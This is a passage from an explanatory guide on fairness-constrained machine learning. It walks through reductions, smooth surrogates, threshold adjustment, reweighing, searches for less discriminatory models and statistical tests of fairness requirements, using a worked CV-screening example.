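Agarwal and colleagues offer a way to get a single model. With two groups and demographic parity, the two cost adjustments always balance, so one number determines both. The team can train a model for each of several values, such as 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and pick the model with the best combination of accuracy and fairness. In their tests, this grid search performed almost as well on new data as the mixture. It also suits large neural networks, because a mixture requires storing every model it might draw, as Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *FIFA*. But the number of models to train grows quickly with the number of groups. Four groups require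 a search in three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

### What happens when the model cannot see the group

In the worked round, the model applied a threshold of 0.6 to group A and 0.4 to group B. US law prohibits group-specific cutoffs like these in employment tests. The algorithm does not require them. It uses group membership to set the weights, and the team can leave it out of the model's features.

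The constraint then works through proxies. For example, 300 CVs from A and 50 from B mention the sports club. If nothing else differs between the groups and the multipliers are the same, selecting a CV that mentions the club adds an average penalty of 0.2 × (300 − 50)/350 = 0.14, so the threshold for these CVs rises to 0.57. The threshold for all other CVs falls to 0.48. The trained model penalises applicants for mentioning the club because most of its members belong to A. This also disadvantages members from B, while an applicant from A gains by leaving the club off her CV. The example lends some support to the objection that training under a constraint uses group membership indirectly, especially when the proxy has nothing to do with the job.

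Agarwal and colleagues tested the algorithm on four data sets, covering incomes, reoffending, bar exams and occupations, and held out a quarter of each for evaluation. The algorithm substantially reduced differences between groups, with little loss of accuracy except on a Dutch census data set on who holds a prestigious occupation, where errors rose the most in relative terms. The models had access to the protected attribute in these tests, so the results do not show how much accuracy a team would lose by withholding it.

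Many systems choose among more than two outcomes. A CV model might sort applicants into "interview", "reserve" and "reject", which a single selection rate can't describe. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the algorithm to such cases by requiring each outcome to occur at the same rate in every group. The extension also lets a team impose several criteria at once. In a comparison with six other methods on ten data sets, the largest reported improvement in fairness was 92%, but typical improvements were smaller. The impossibility theorems still apply to the extension. Agarwal and colleagues note that their own method's guarantees become empty when the criteria contradict each other.

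### Why neural networks need a substitute for the count

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the software calculates the gradient, which is how the error would change if each of the network's weights moved slightly, and then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure can't directly adjust a selection rate, because a slight change in the weights usually moves nobody across the threshold, so the rate stays the same and its gradient is zero. When somebody does cross, the rate jumps, and the gradient doesn't exist at that point.

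Developers therefore replace the count with a smooth substitute, where each applicant contributes an amount that changes gradually with their score. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes the first two kinds of substitute below. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) compares the first kind with the last two.

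| Substitute | What each applicant contributes |
|---|---|
| Linear | Their distance from the threshold, negative if they are below it |
| Convex-concave | Their distance if they are below the threshold, and zero if they are above it |
| Sigmoid | A number between 0 and 1 that rises along an S-shaped curve and equals 0.5 at the threshold |
| Smoothed step | A number close to 0 or 1, except near the threshold |

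The best-known method of this type uses the linear substitute. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, limit the covariance between a person's group and their signed distance d from the threshold:

(1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) × dᵢ

Here z is 1 for members of one group and 0 for the other, z̄ is its average, and N is the number of people. For simple models such as logistic regression, this limit is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. The method also works in reverse, minimizing the covariance while keeping accuracy above a set level. Zafar and colleagues designed that version with the business-necessity defence in mind.

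Zafar and colleagues show that if selection rates are equal, the covariance will be close to zero in a large sample. But selection rates can differ even when the covariance is zero. Khatti and colleagues prove that the covariance is proportional to the difference between the groups' average signed distances from the threshold. Two groups can have the same average but very different shares of applicants above the threshold. Suppose 400 of group A's 1,000 applicants are one point above the threshold and 600 are one point below. Of group B's 1,000 applicants, 100 are seven points above and 900 are one point below. Both averages are −0.2, so the covariance is zero, yet the model selects 40% of A and 10% of B.

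Substitutes that stay between 0 and 1 are safer but can also be misleading. If everyone in A contributes 0.51 and everyone in B contributes 0.49, the substitute shows a gap of 2 points, while the model selects all of A and none of B. Making the curve steeper fixes this by moving nearly everyone's contribution close to 0 or 1. If every contribution is within γ of 0 or 1 and the substitute's gap is at most ε, the real gap is at most (ε + γ)/(1 − γ). Khatti and colleagues give the limit as ε + γ, which is slightly too low, as the example above shows. For ε = 5 points and γ = 1 point, the real gap can't exceed 6.1 points.

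Khatti and colleagues confirmed in experiments that steepness matters. They trained networks to keep the selection-rate ratio above a chosen level. With an ordinary sigmoid, the substitute met the target but the real ratio fell well short. The two matched closely when the curve was 50 times as steep. The researchers expected that steeper curves might make training harder, but did not find this.

### Penalties and hard constraints

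The easiest way to use a substitute is to add it to the training error as a penalty:

training error + strength × unfairness

*Constrained Learning Algorithms*, a teaching text, describes a penalty for logistic regression that grows as the predictions reveal more about people's groups. It also describes adversarial training, which replaces the penalty formula with a second network trained to predict each person's group from the first network's predictions. Training penalizes the first network when the second predicts groups accurately. To aim for equalized odds instead of demographic parity, the developer also gives the second network the true label.

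When a team trains a model with a fairness penalty, it sets the penalty's strength and finds out by trial what gap results. A requirement that true positive rates differ by at most 5 points does not translate into any particular strength. Khatti and colleagues found an irregular relationship between penalty strength and fairness, and on data about law students a stronger penalty sometimes made the model less fair. With a hard constraint, the team sets the tolerance directly. In Khatti and colleagues' tests of this approach, the measured fairness ratio rose steadily with the required level.

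A hard constraint can require exact equality. In *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, Barthakur and Chamon (2025) train a network with penalties that rise and fall as in the reductions algorithm, but they update the penalties after every small training step and keep only one model. They point out that very small tolerances can make the optimisation numerically unstable, and that it is hard to predict how a looser tolerance changes the solution. On the COMPAS data, requiring exact parity produced about as small a gap as a tolerance of 0.01 points, while a tolerance of one point left a noticeably larger gap. The difference matters little to a company with a 5-point tolerance. The same method can prescribe a rate for every group. Requiring a 50% rate for each group was as accurate as requiring only equal rates, but a US employer that did this would be setting a quota.

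In *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026) build the constraint into the network by adding a final layer. This layer replaces the scores for a batch of people with the closest set of scores whose group averages differ by no more than the tolerance. The three-score model has average scores of 0.40 in A and 0.20 in B, so with a tolerance of 0.05, the layer would lower every score in A by 0.075 and raise every score in B by the same amount.

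They tested the layer on two sets of face photographs, where the task was to detect a smile or to tell whether someone was over 30. The table shows accuracy for one of five network designs. All three methods met the constraints.

| Method | Smile | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Layer present during training | 91.8% | 80.8% |
| Same correction added after training | 88.8% | 76.5% |
| Penalty | 50.1% | 55.1% |

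The guarantee covers only average scores, but decisions depend on the threshold. After the correction, the three-score model would select 300 people from A and 200 from B at a threshold of 0.5, so the selection rates would differ by 10 points although the averages differ by 5. The layer also needs to know everyone's group when it makes the decision, and in US hiring it would amount to adjusting scores by race or sex. A person's adjusted score also depends on who else is in the batch. For small batches, Troxell and colleagues instead use a penalty that rises and falls, which allows individual batches to break the limit as long as the average gap settles within it over time.

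### A benchmark on census data

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, compared several ways of training the same small network to predict whether people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000, using census records of 17,917 people. In the data, 30.8% of white people and 20.7% of others earned more than that. The constraint limited the difference between the two groups' average training loss, a smooth measure of how wrong the predictions are.

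They tested four constrained methods:

- The augmented Lagrangian method raises the price of a constraint while the network breaks it.
- A smoothed version of that method adds a term that discourages sudden changes.
- The switching method works on accuracy while the constraint holds and on the constraint when it does not.
- Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at each step, using random samples of the data.

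The table gives averages over ten runs, measured on people whose records were not used in training. Gaps are in percentage points. They are twice the published figures because those measure each group's distance from the midpoint between the two groups.

| Method | Errors | Gap in selection rates | Average gap in true and false positive rates | Average gap in predictive values and false omission rates |
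|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness measure | 20.9% | 20 | 31 | 12 |
| Penalty | 21.1% | 18 | 28 | 11 |
| Switching | 21.2% | 21 | 34 | 13 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 17 | 25 | 11 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 24.4% | 12 | 23 | 44 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 22.3% | 17 | 22 | 9 |

The switching method satisfied the constraint best, but its decisions were no fairer than those of the network trained without a constraint. Equal losses mean the predictions are equally wrong on average in each group, but there can still be large differences in who is selected. A team with a requirement about true positive rates should therefore constrain those rates, or a close substitute, rather than whatever quantity its software handles most easily.

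Kliachkin and colleagues conclude that the two augmented Lagrangian methods offer the best compromise. The smoothed version reduced all three gaps, but it left a 17-point gap in selection rates, which would still fail most tolerances. The unsmoothed version narrowed the selection-rate gap the most, but the gap in the last column nearly quadrupled. With Stochastic Ghost, the selection-rate figure varied about five times as much from run to run as it did without a constraint, so a team would have to train several models and could not assume that the next one would behave similarly. The researchers know of no algorithm with a mathematical guarantee for problems in which both the error and the constraint are irregular functions that the software can only estimate from samples.

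### Tolerances that only a useless model can meet

A model that selects nobody satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds exactly, so these constraints can always be met. When the tolerance is too strict for the data, the result is a model that no longer distinguishes between people. In the penalty results on the face photographs, for example, accuracy on smiles was 50.1%, no better than tossing a coin. In another of Troxell and colleagues' tests, on loans to small businesses, a strong penalty led the network to give every applicant the same prediction.

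A model's collapse into predicting the same outcome for everyone is harder to notice when that outcome is common. Khatti and colleagues trained a network to predict which Americans earn more than $50,000, and required a ratio of at least 0.8 between women and men on selection rates, on a second measure, or on both. Accuracy on the training data was 81.4% with the limit on selection rates alone, 84.6% with the limit on the second measure alone, and 75.7% with both. About 76% of the people in the data set earn $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everyone would have been slightly more accurate than the network with both limits, and would also have met them. Khatti and colleagues present that network as a success because it met both limits to within a tiny margin.

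Models with limited capacity face the trade-off between fairness and accuracy sooner. *Setting Fairness Goals with the TensorFlow Constrained Optimization Library* (Zaldivar, 2020), which introduces a Google tool for constrained training, shows a simple linear model that can equalise both error rates across groups only by making the false positive rates very high or the true positive rates very low. A related danger is levelling down, in which the algorithm equalises accuracy by making worse predictions for the groups that are easier to predict.

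Zaldivar recommends setting a minimum for each group instead, such as 75% accuracy, so that one group's results aren't lowered to match another's. For the CV model, the company could require a true positive rate of at least 75% in both groups alongside the 5-point limit on the difference, which would rule out a model that selects nobody. Unlike a limit on differences, a minimum can be impossible to meet if the team also limits false positives. In the reductions algorithm, the penalty weight on the unmet requirement then rises towards B and stays there, a sign that the team needs to find better data or change the requirement.

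### Constraints that hold in training and fail on new data

A training algorithm enforces the fairness constraint on past applicants, but the model has to meet it for future ones. A large network can satisfy the constraint by memorising its training data and may then violate it on new applicants. Deng and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, under a constraint of equalized odds between women and men. The table shows how far the best model at each tolerance violated that constraint.

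| Tolerance | Violation in training | Violation on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7% | 20.3% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 17.9% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 26.2% |

The network exceeded its fairness tolerance even on the training data, and by much more on new photographs. In a similar experiment, the gap between training and new data was more than ten times as large for fairness as for accuracy, so a team that checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Setting a stricter tolerance to leave room for error did not reliably help, since the violation on new photographs was larger with a 1% tolerance than with a 5% one.

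Small groups are the main reason a constrained model is less fair on new people than in training. In Agarwal and colleagues' theorem, the possible error in each fairness requirement typically shrinks with the square root of the number of people it averages over, so halving the error takes four times as many people. In the CV example, the smallest group that equalized odds averages over is the 200 qualified applicants from B, out of 2,000 applicants overall. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that, in networks trained on COMPAS data with sex as the protected attribute, every constrained method tested was less fair on new people than in training, and the difference was largest when there was little data.

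Exact constraints can be fragile for another reason. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) found that a solver often meets a strict limit on selection rates by giving many people scores almost exactly at the threshold, where it can put them on whichever side balances the count. Slightly different applicants then fall on the other side, and the rates are no longer balanced. A team can check for this by counting how many people score very close to the threshold before and after adding the constraint.

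Several remedies work during training. Deng and colleagues require the network to classify members of smaller groups by a wider margin, so that a small change in the data is less likely to flip the decision. At the 1% tolerance, this cut the fairness violation on new photographs from 20.3% to 2.8%. With a much smaller model on two simpler data sets, the benefit was modest on one and close to zero on the other.

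Zaldivar suggests measuring the constraint on a separate data set in which small groups have a larger share, while measuring accuracy on the original data. His example is a filter for abusive comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Only 1.3% of the comments mention sexuality, and many of those are abusive, so an ordinary network learns to treat the topic as a sign of abuse. With the rebalanced data and a limit of 2% on the false positive rate for each of four sensitive topics, the network wrongly flagged far fewer comments on those topics and stayed almost as accurate. Rebalancing makes training less erratic, but doing it only by repeating the same few records adds no information about a group.

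*PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) derives an upper limit on how unfair a model is likely to be to people outside its training data, and trains the model to reduce that limit. Earlier guarantees mostly applied to models that had already been trained. The method covers single models as well as classifiers that pick a model at random for each prediction, so a company could seek such a guarantee without adding randomness to its decisions about applicants.

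## Changing the data, the thresholds or the choice of model instead

Some teams cannot train under a constraint, perhaps because a vendor supplies the finished model. They can instead weight the data before training, adjust the decisions afterwards, or train many ordinary models and pick one. The model with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 illustrates all three options. With a threshold of 0.5, it selects 45% of group A and 20% of group B, and 84% of its decisions are correct.

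### Reweighing the data

Reweighing gives each past applicant a weight, so that the label no longer depends on the group in the weighted data. For an applicant from group g with label y:

weight = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g and Y = y)

The top of the fraction is the share of the data that such applicants would make up if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is their actual share. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) credit the formula to Kamiran and Calders in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*. In the CV example, half of the applicants come from each group, and 30% of all applicants are qualified.

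| Past applicant | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, A | 15% | 20% | 0.75 | 300 |
| Unqualified, A | 35% | 30% | 1.17 | 700 |
| Qualified, B | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 300 |
| Unqualified, B | 35% | 40% | 0.875 | 700 |

Both groups now have a base rate of 30%. A model trained on these data can still select them at different rates, because the weights equalize the base rates but not the distribution of features. Suppose the features show only which of the three scores an applicant has. If the model is also given each applicant's group, it selects people whose original chance of being qualified is above 61% in A or 37% in B. It rejects the 150 applicants from A with a score of 0.5 but selects those from B with the same score, so the selection rates are 30% in A and 20% in B.

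If group membership is not an input to the model, weighting the data does not change whom it selects, and the gap stays at 25 points. The model has to treat everyone with a score of 0.5 alike, and it still selects them all because 52% of them are qualified in the weighted data.

The counts fix the weights, so a team cannot set the formula to produce a gap of at most 5 points. Saini and colleagues instead searched for good weights with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most successful candidates. The benefit depended strongly on the fairness measure. Across 11 data sets, the weights found this way beat the formula's weights and equal weights most often when the goal was demographic parity. The formula also suits demographic parity best. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) found that it narrowed gaps in selection rates more than gaps in true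 positive rates.

### Adjusting decisions after training

Hardt and colleagues leave the model alone and change how the company turns scores into decisions. Their method starts with a curve for each group. For every possible threshold, the team calculates the group's false positive rate and true positive rate, and plots the first horizontally and the second vertically. The result, called an ROC curve, runs from the bottom left corner, where the model selects nobody, to the top right, where it selects everybody. The three-score model has only these points:

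| Lowest score selected | False positive rate, A | True positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | True positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (nobody selected) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 67.5% | 0.6% | 22.5% |
| 0.5 | 17.5% | 86.3% | 10% | 60% |
| 0.1 (everybody selected) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Equal opportunity requires points at the same height on both curves. If the scores are finely graded, the team can always find such points with one fixed threshold per group. With only three possible scores, no threshold for A matches B's true positive rate of 60%. To match it, the company would have to select A's applicants with a score of 0.9 by lottery, giving each an 89% chance.

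Equalized odds is harder, because both groups must be at the same point, and the curves may cross only where the model performs badly. A company has more options if it chooses between thresholds at random. If it uses one threshold for a randomly chosen half of a group and another for the rest, the group's rates fall halfway between the two points. By mixing thresholds, the company can reach any point between the group's curve and the diagonal, along which decisions are no better than chance. Equalized odds can hold wherever the two groups' regions overlap. The best point lies on the upper edge of the overlap, which follows whichever curve is lower, so the results for both groups are limited by how well the model predicts the group it predicts worse.

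In the example, the most accurate point that both groups can share has a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 60%. B reaches it with the existing threshold of 0.5. Hardt and colleagues' approach then requires the company to make worse decisions about A. The company could apply a threshold of 0.9 to a random 80% of A's applicants and, regardless of score, select another 6% and reject the remaining 14%. The true positive rate is then 0.8 × 67.5% + 6% = 60%, and the false positive rate is 0.8 × 5% + 6% = 10%. Accuracy falls from 84% to 81%. Nobody in B benefits, and the number of qualified applicants selected from A drops from 345 to 240.

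A tolerance, which lets the groups' rates differ by a set amount, removes most of this loss. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives a linear program that finds the best point for each group under a given tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, A could have a true positive rate of 65% and a false positive rate of 5%, and accuracy would be 83.5%. This example still needs a small lottery, but in one of the paper's examples, a 5-point tolerance makes randomness unnecessary.

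Threshold adjustment requires the system to know each new applicant's group and use it in the decision. US law prohibits this for employment tests, and many lenders do not have the data. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) describes a version that can instead use the estimated probability that someone with the applicant's features belongs to each group. For a CV that mentions the sports club, the estimate for A would be 86%. The company would no longer need to ask about race or sex, but it would be guessing them and acting on the guess, which may be no easier to defend. The method does not require retraining, and it can limit how many decisions differ from those of an existing model.

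### Choosing among equally accurate models

A team can often reduce the gap by choosing a different model, because many models make the same number of mistakes but about different people. In the example, applicants with a score of 0.5 are as likely to be qualified as not, so selecting or rejecting them doesn't change expected accuracy. All four models below are right 84% of the time.

| Whom the model selects among those with a score of 0.5 | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B | Gap in points |
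|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 45% | 20% | 25 |
| B only | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| A only | 45% | 5% | 40 |
| Neither group | 30% | 5% | 25 |

A real model that is not given the applicants' group would need features that happen to separate these applicants. Ordinary training produces some variety among models by chance, since it depends on random starting values and on which records the algorithm samples. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) calls this model multiplicity and argues that, with some effort, a company can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model than its first one.

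For *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) measured this variety by training about 4 million small models on income, employment and mortgage data. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models for the same task, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. However, each model learned from at most 3,000 records, and the researchers expect less variation with the much larger data sets that lenders use.

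A low gap on one set of data may be partly luck. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, chose the model with the smallest gap out of 100 and tested it on new people. On census data about income, its gap was 4.5 points below the candidates' average for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and at most 1 for random forests, which combine many trees. On data about 1,000 German borrowers, where the gap was already small, they found no significant reduction. The claim that a better model can almost certainly be found is therefore too strong for small data sets and simple retraining.

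A search that uses group membership directly can achieve much more. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, start from the most accurate decisions and reverse those that reduce accuracy least. If someone's chance of being qualified is p, reversing the decision about them lowers the expected number of correct decisions by |2p − 1|, which is zero for a score of 0.5 and 0.8 for a score of 0.9 or 0.1. In the example, rejecting A's 150 applicants with a score of 0.5 reduces the gap to 10 points without lowering expected accuracy. Closing the rest of the gap by selecting 100 more people from B lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 80, or 4 points of accuracy.

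On the German data and a health data set, Dai and colleagues could remove the gap in selection rates while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy. On the income data, the loss was slightly more than 2 points. Models drawn at random from those with similar accuracy were much less fair. But these results are lists of decisions about particular people, and ordinary training may not be able to produce a model that makes them. The method reverses the decisions in each group that lower accuracy least when changed, which amounts to giving each group its own threshold. It would therefore face the same legal objection if a company used it on new applicants.

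### How far a search can go

Laufer and colleagues calculate how good a model must be before equal selection rates would make it worse. They define a model's utility as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ expresses how much false positives matter. They prove that a model with no gap and at least the same utility exists only if the original model's utility is no higher than

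1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (p₁ − p₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with and without the outcome, and p₁ and p₂ are the base rates, with p₁ the higher. In the CV example, setting λ to 7/3 makes utility rank models in the same order as accuracy. The limit is then 1 − (1,000/600) × 0.2 = 0.67, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The original CV model, with true positive rates of 80% in both groups, is 87% accurate, so a company could not use this theorem to argue that its accuracy makes the 14-point gap unavoidable. A claimant could not use it to prove that a better model is available either, because the theorem allows decisions that only someone who already knew the labels could make.

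Finding the least discriminatory model is computationally hard in general (NP-hard). But Laufer and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm with full information about the population can get arbitrarily close to it, so the computational difficulty is a weak excuse for not searching.

A company still needs to know when it can reasonably stop training new models. Hays and colleagues propose a rule based on the most that one more model could be expected to help. They take the largest possible improvement and multiply it by an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat the best one so far. If the smallest gap so far is 10 points and the chance of beating it is at most 2%, another model will reduce the gap by at most 0.2 points on average. The company stops when that reduction is worth less to it than the cost of training another model. In the experiments, the true expected gain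 fell to hundredths of a percentage point per model after about 60 models. Because the rule relies on few assumptions, a company following it would often train tens of models more than necessary, and sometimes many more.

A company that searches in good faith can still reject the model that later turns out to be best. On the income data, Laufer and colleagues' procedure picked the candidate with the smallest gap on new people between 30% and 73% of the time, depending on the type of model. On the German data it did so less than 2% of the time, hardly better than picking at random from 100 candidates. They conclude that it may be unwise to penalise a company just because it considered and rejected a better model. Conversely, a claimant could present a model that looks perfectly accurate and equal only because it has memorised past applicants.

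Most US lenders search much less thoroughly than these experiments did. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. Most described removing one feature at a time and retraining, so a model with 50 features yields only 50 alternatives. A few described training thousands of candidates and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best.

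Fear of disparate-treatment claims explains part of the difference. Many lenders withhold demographic data from model developers, and one engineer said developers were told to change a model without seeing the analysis that had found the problem. Another lender gave developers an automatic bias estimate but limited how often they could run it, because 150 runs might reveal the demographic data indirectly.

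Lenders also disagreed about how much performance they could give up. Some modelling teams refused to accept any loss, although one participant pointed out that lenders let models deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining them. A team can avoid this argument by setting an accuracy tolerance before the search, just as it sets one for fairness.

### How the methods compare

Cruz and Hardt carried out the largest comparison of these methods. The 2016 threshold method, which Hardt co-developed, performed best. The main experiments covered five tasks based on US census surveys, such as predicting income or employment, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records and four racial groups. For each task, they trained 1,000 models using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, including the reductions algorithm and two methods that alter the data. They then took the model with the most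 accurate scores and adjusted its thresholds to meet each tolerance for equalized odds, in steps of one percentage point.

On data kept out of training, this single model matched or beat all 1,000 models at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Further experiments, including one on medical spending, gave the same result and brought the total to 11,000 models. Training with the reductions algorithm took about ten times as long as training an ordinary model of the same type.

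Cruz and Hardt identify two errors that had made threshold adjustment look worse in earlier comparisons:

- **Different tolerances.** Researchers usually adjusted thresholds until the error rates were exactly equal, but compared the result with methods that left some difference. The looser methods naturally kept more accuracy.
- **Different underlying models.** A new fairness method might start from a better learning algorithm, so its advantage had nothing to do with how it achieved fairness.

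"Unprocessing" corrects the second error. It takes a model trained for fairness and chooses the thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. The result shows how good the underlying scores are, so researchers can compare them with an ordinary model's scores and then adjust both models to the same tolerance.

Fairness methods applied during training can still be useful. On three of the five census tasks, the model with the most accurate scores had been trained with one. Hardt and colleagues proved that threshold adjustment is nearly optimal if the scores are close to the best possible predictions from the available features. That condition is plausible for large tables of census data, but less so for small data sets or for images, where Troxell and colleagues got better accuracy by correcting for unfairness during training than afterwards.

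Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested the methods with models trained on artificial records produced with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's record has much influence on the result. Their benchmark covered eight fairness methods and four data sets, each with two groups and about 5,000 to 48,000 records. The two leading methods that act after training were an equalized-odds adjustment and one that changes decisions close to the threshold in favour of the disadvantaged group.

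Angelozzi and Arcolezi scored each result by its distance from perfect accuracy (or a related measure) and no gap between groups. The better of the two leading methods beat the best method that alters the data in 73% of comparisons, and the best method used during training in 79%. The reductions algorithm kept more accuracy but narrowed the gaps less. The eight methods usually reduced gaps between groups in selection rates and true positive rates, but on average they widened the gap in accuracy.

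This supports Cruz and Hardt's conclusion, though less strongly than the percentages suggest. The researchers compared methods at whatever level of fairness each one reached, so the ranking depends on weighting accuracy and fairness equally in the score. They also excluded a third, less reliable adjustment method from the winning category. They tuned the adjustments on real records but trained the models on artificial ones, though repeating the test with private data for tuning did not change the conclusion.

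Neither comparison helps a US employer that is not allowed to use group membership in decisions. If A and B are racial groups, the CV company should first search for a better model and try a lower threshold for everyone. If those steps are not enough, it can consider a constraint in training, with legal advice. It can still calculate what separate thresholds would achieve on past applicants to judge how much room for improvement remains.

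| Method | Criteria it suits | What the team needs | Where it uses group membership, and the legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Demographic parity, approximately | Labels and groups for the training data, and software that accepts weights | Training only; disputed in the US |
| Constraint in training | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds | Labels and groups for the training data, and control over training | Usually training only; disputed in the US, especially if it fixes selection rates |
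| Separate thresholds | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds | Scores from any model, a past sample with labels and groups, and each new person's group | Every decision; prohibited for US employment tests |
| Adjustment by estimated group | Demographic parity, equalized odds | Scores, features and a model that estimates the group | An estimate in every decision; open to a similar legal challenge |
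| Search among models | Any criterion the team can measure, including predictive parity | Cheap retraining, and separate samples with groups for choosing and testing | Choosing and testing only; the easiest to defend in the US |

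## Testing whether a model meets its fairness requirement

A team has to show that its finished model will stay within the tolerance for future applicants, whichever method it used to narrow the gap. The company in the CV example allows true positive rates to differ between groups by at most 5 percentage points. On its 2,000 test CVs, the model selects 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, so the measured gap is zero. Another 2,000 CVs would give slightly different rates, and the true gap could still be larger than 5 points.

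### How precisely a sample measures a gap

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range around the measured value. If many teams each drew a sample and calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true gap. For a difference between two rates, the interval extends in each direction by

1.96 × √(r_A(1 − r_A)/n_A + r_B(1 − r_B)/n_B)

In this formula, r is a group's rate and n is the number of people used to calculate it. For true positive rates, n is the number of qualified applicants, 400 in A and 200 in B. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.16/400 + 0.16/200) = 0.068, or 6.8 points, so a true gap of 6 points would be consistent with the company's measured gap of zero.

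The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so cutting it from 6.8 points to 2, a factor of 3.4, takes 3.4² times as many applicants, or about 11,500 per group. Adding applicants only from A would help little, because B's 200 qualified applicants would leave a margin of 5.5 points even if the company knew A's rate exactly. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) accordingly sets a minimum sample size for each group rather than for the total.

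### Who has to prove what

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no gap and rejects that assumption only if the data strongly contradict it. Small samples rarely do, so a company that treats "no significant difference" as a pass has a reason to test on as few people as possible. Some recent methods have this weakness. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model if the confidence interval for each group's disparity contains zero, and a small enough sample makes the interval wide enough to contain it.

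Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, reverse the burden of proof with equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to check that a generic drug works like the original. The test starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the company has to disprove it. In practice, the team calculates a 90% interval, which uses 1.645 in place of 1.96 and leaves a 5% chance of error on each side. There are three possible verdicts:

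- The model passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance.
- It fails if the whole interval lies outside the tolerance.
- Otherwise there is insufficient information, which does not count as a pass.

The table applies both tests to the CV example, with a tolerance of 5 points and true positive rates of about 80%.

| Applicants per group | Measured gap | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalence verdict |
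|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | −5.7 to 5.7 | No | Insufficient information |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.3 to 11.7 | No | Insufficient information |
| 5,000 | 1 | −1.5 to 3.5 | No | Pass |
| 5,000 | 9 | 6.5 to 11.5 | Yes | Fail |
| 20,000 | 2 | 0.7 to 3.3 | Yes | Pass |

A model with a measured gap of 6 points, which exceeds the tolerance, passes the significance test, but a model with a gap of 2 points in a large sample fails it. The company cannot pass the equivalence test with 1,000 applicants per group, even if it measures no gap, because it needs at least 1,300.

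It will want more than that, because the measured gap will rarely be exactly zero. Huang and Hooker give a formula for the sample size, based on a pilot sample of n₀ people in which the measured gap has a standard error of σ:

n ≥ n₀σ²(z₁ + z₂)²/(expected gap − tolerance)²

For a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model and an 80% chance of passing a good one, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.84. The CV sample has a σ of 0.0346, so the formula gives about 3,000 applicants per group for a model with no true gap. This is too few, because the formula accounts for the measured gap being too large in only one direction, and when the true gap is zero, the measured gap can be too large in either. With 3,000 applicants per group, the chance of passing is only 60%. Raising it to 80% takes about 4,100 per group. If the true gap is 3 points, the company needs about 18,500 per group.

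Equivalence testing is the better choice when a company has to show that it meets a requirement, but a small employer with a fair model may never collect enough data to pass. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) calls the two starting assumptions the optimist's and the pessimist's. The choice between them determines who has the burden of proof, and it affects the verdict more when the group is smaller. If a model must be correct for at least 70% of the people in every group, then in a group of 1,000, the optimist objects if accuracy is below about 67%, and the pessimist accepts the model if accuracy is above about 72%. In a group of 20, the optimist objects only if the model is correct for 10 people or fewer, and the pessimist accepts it only if it is correct for at least 17.

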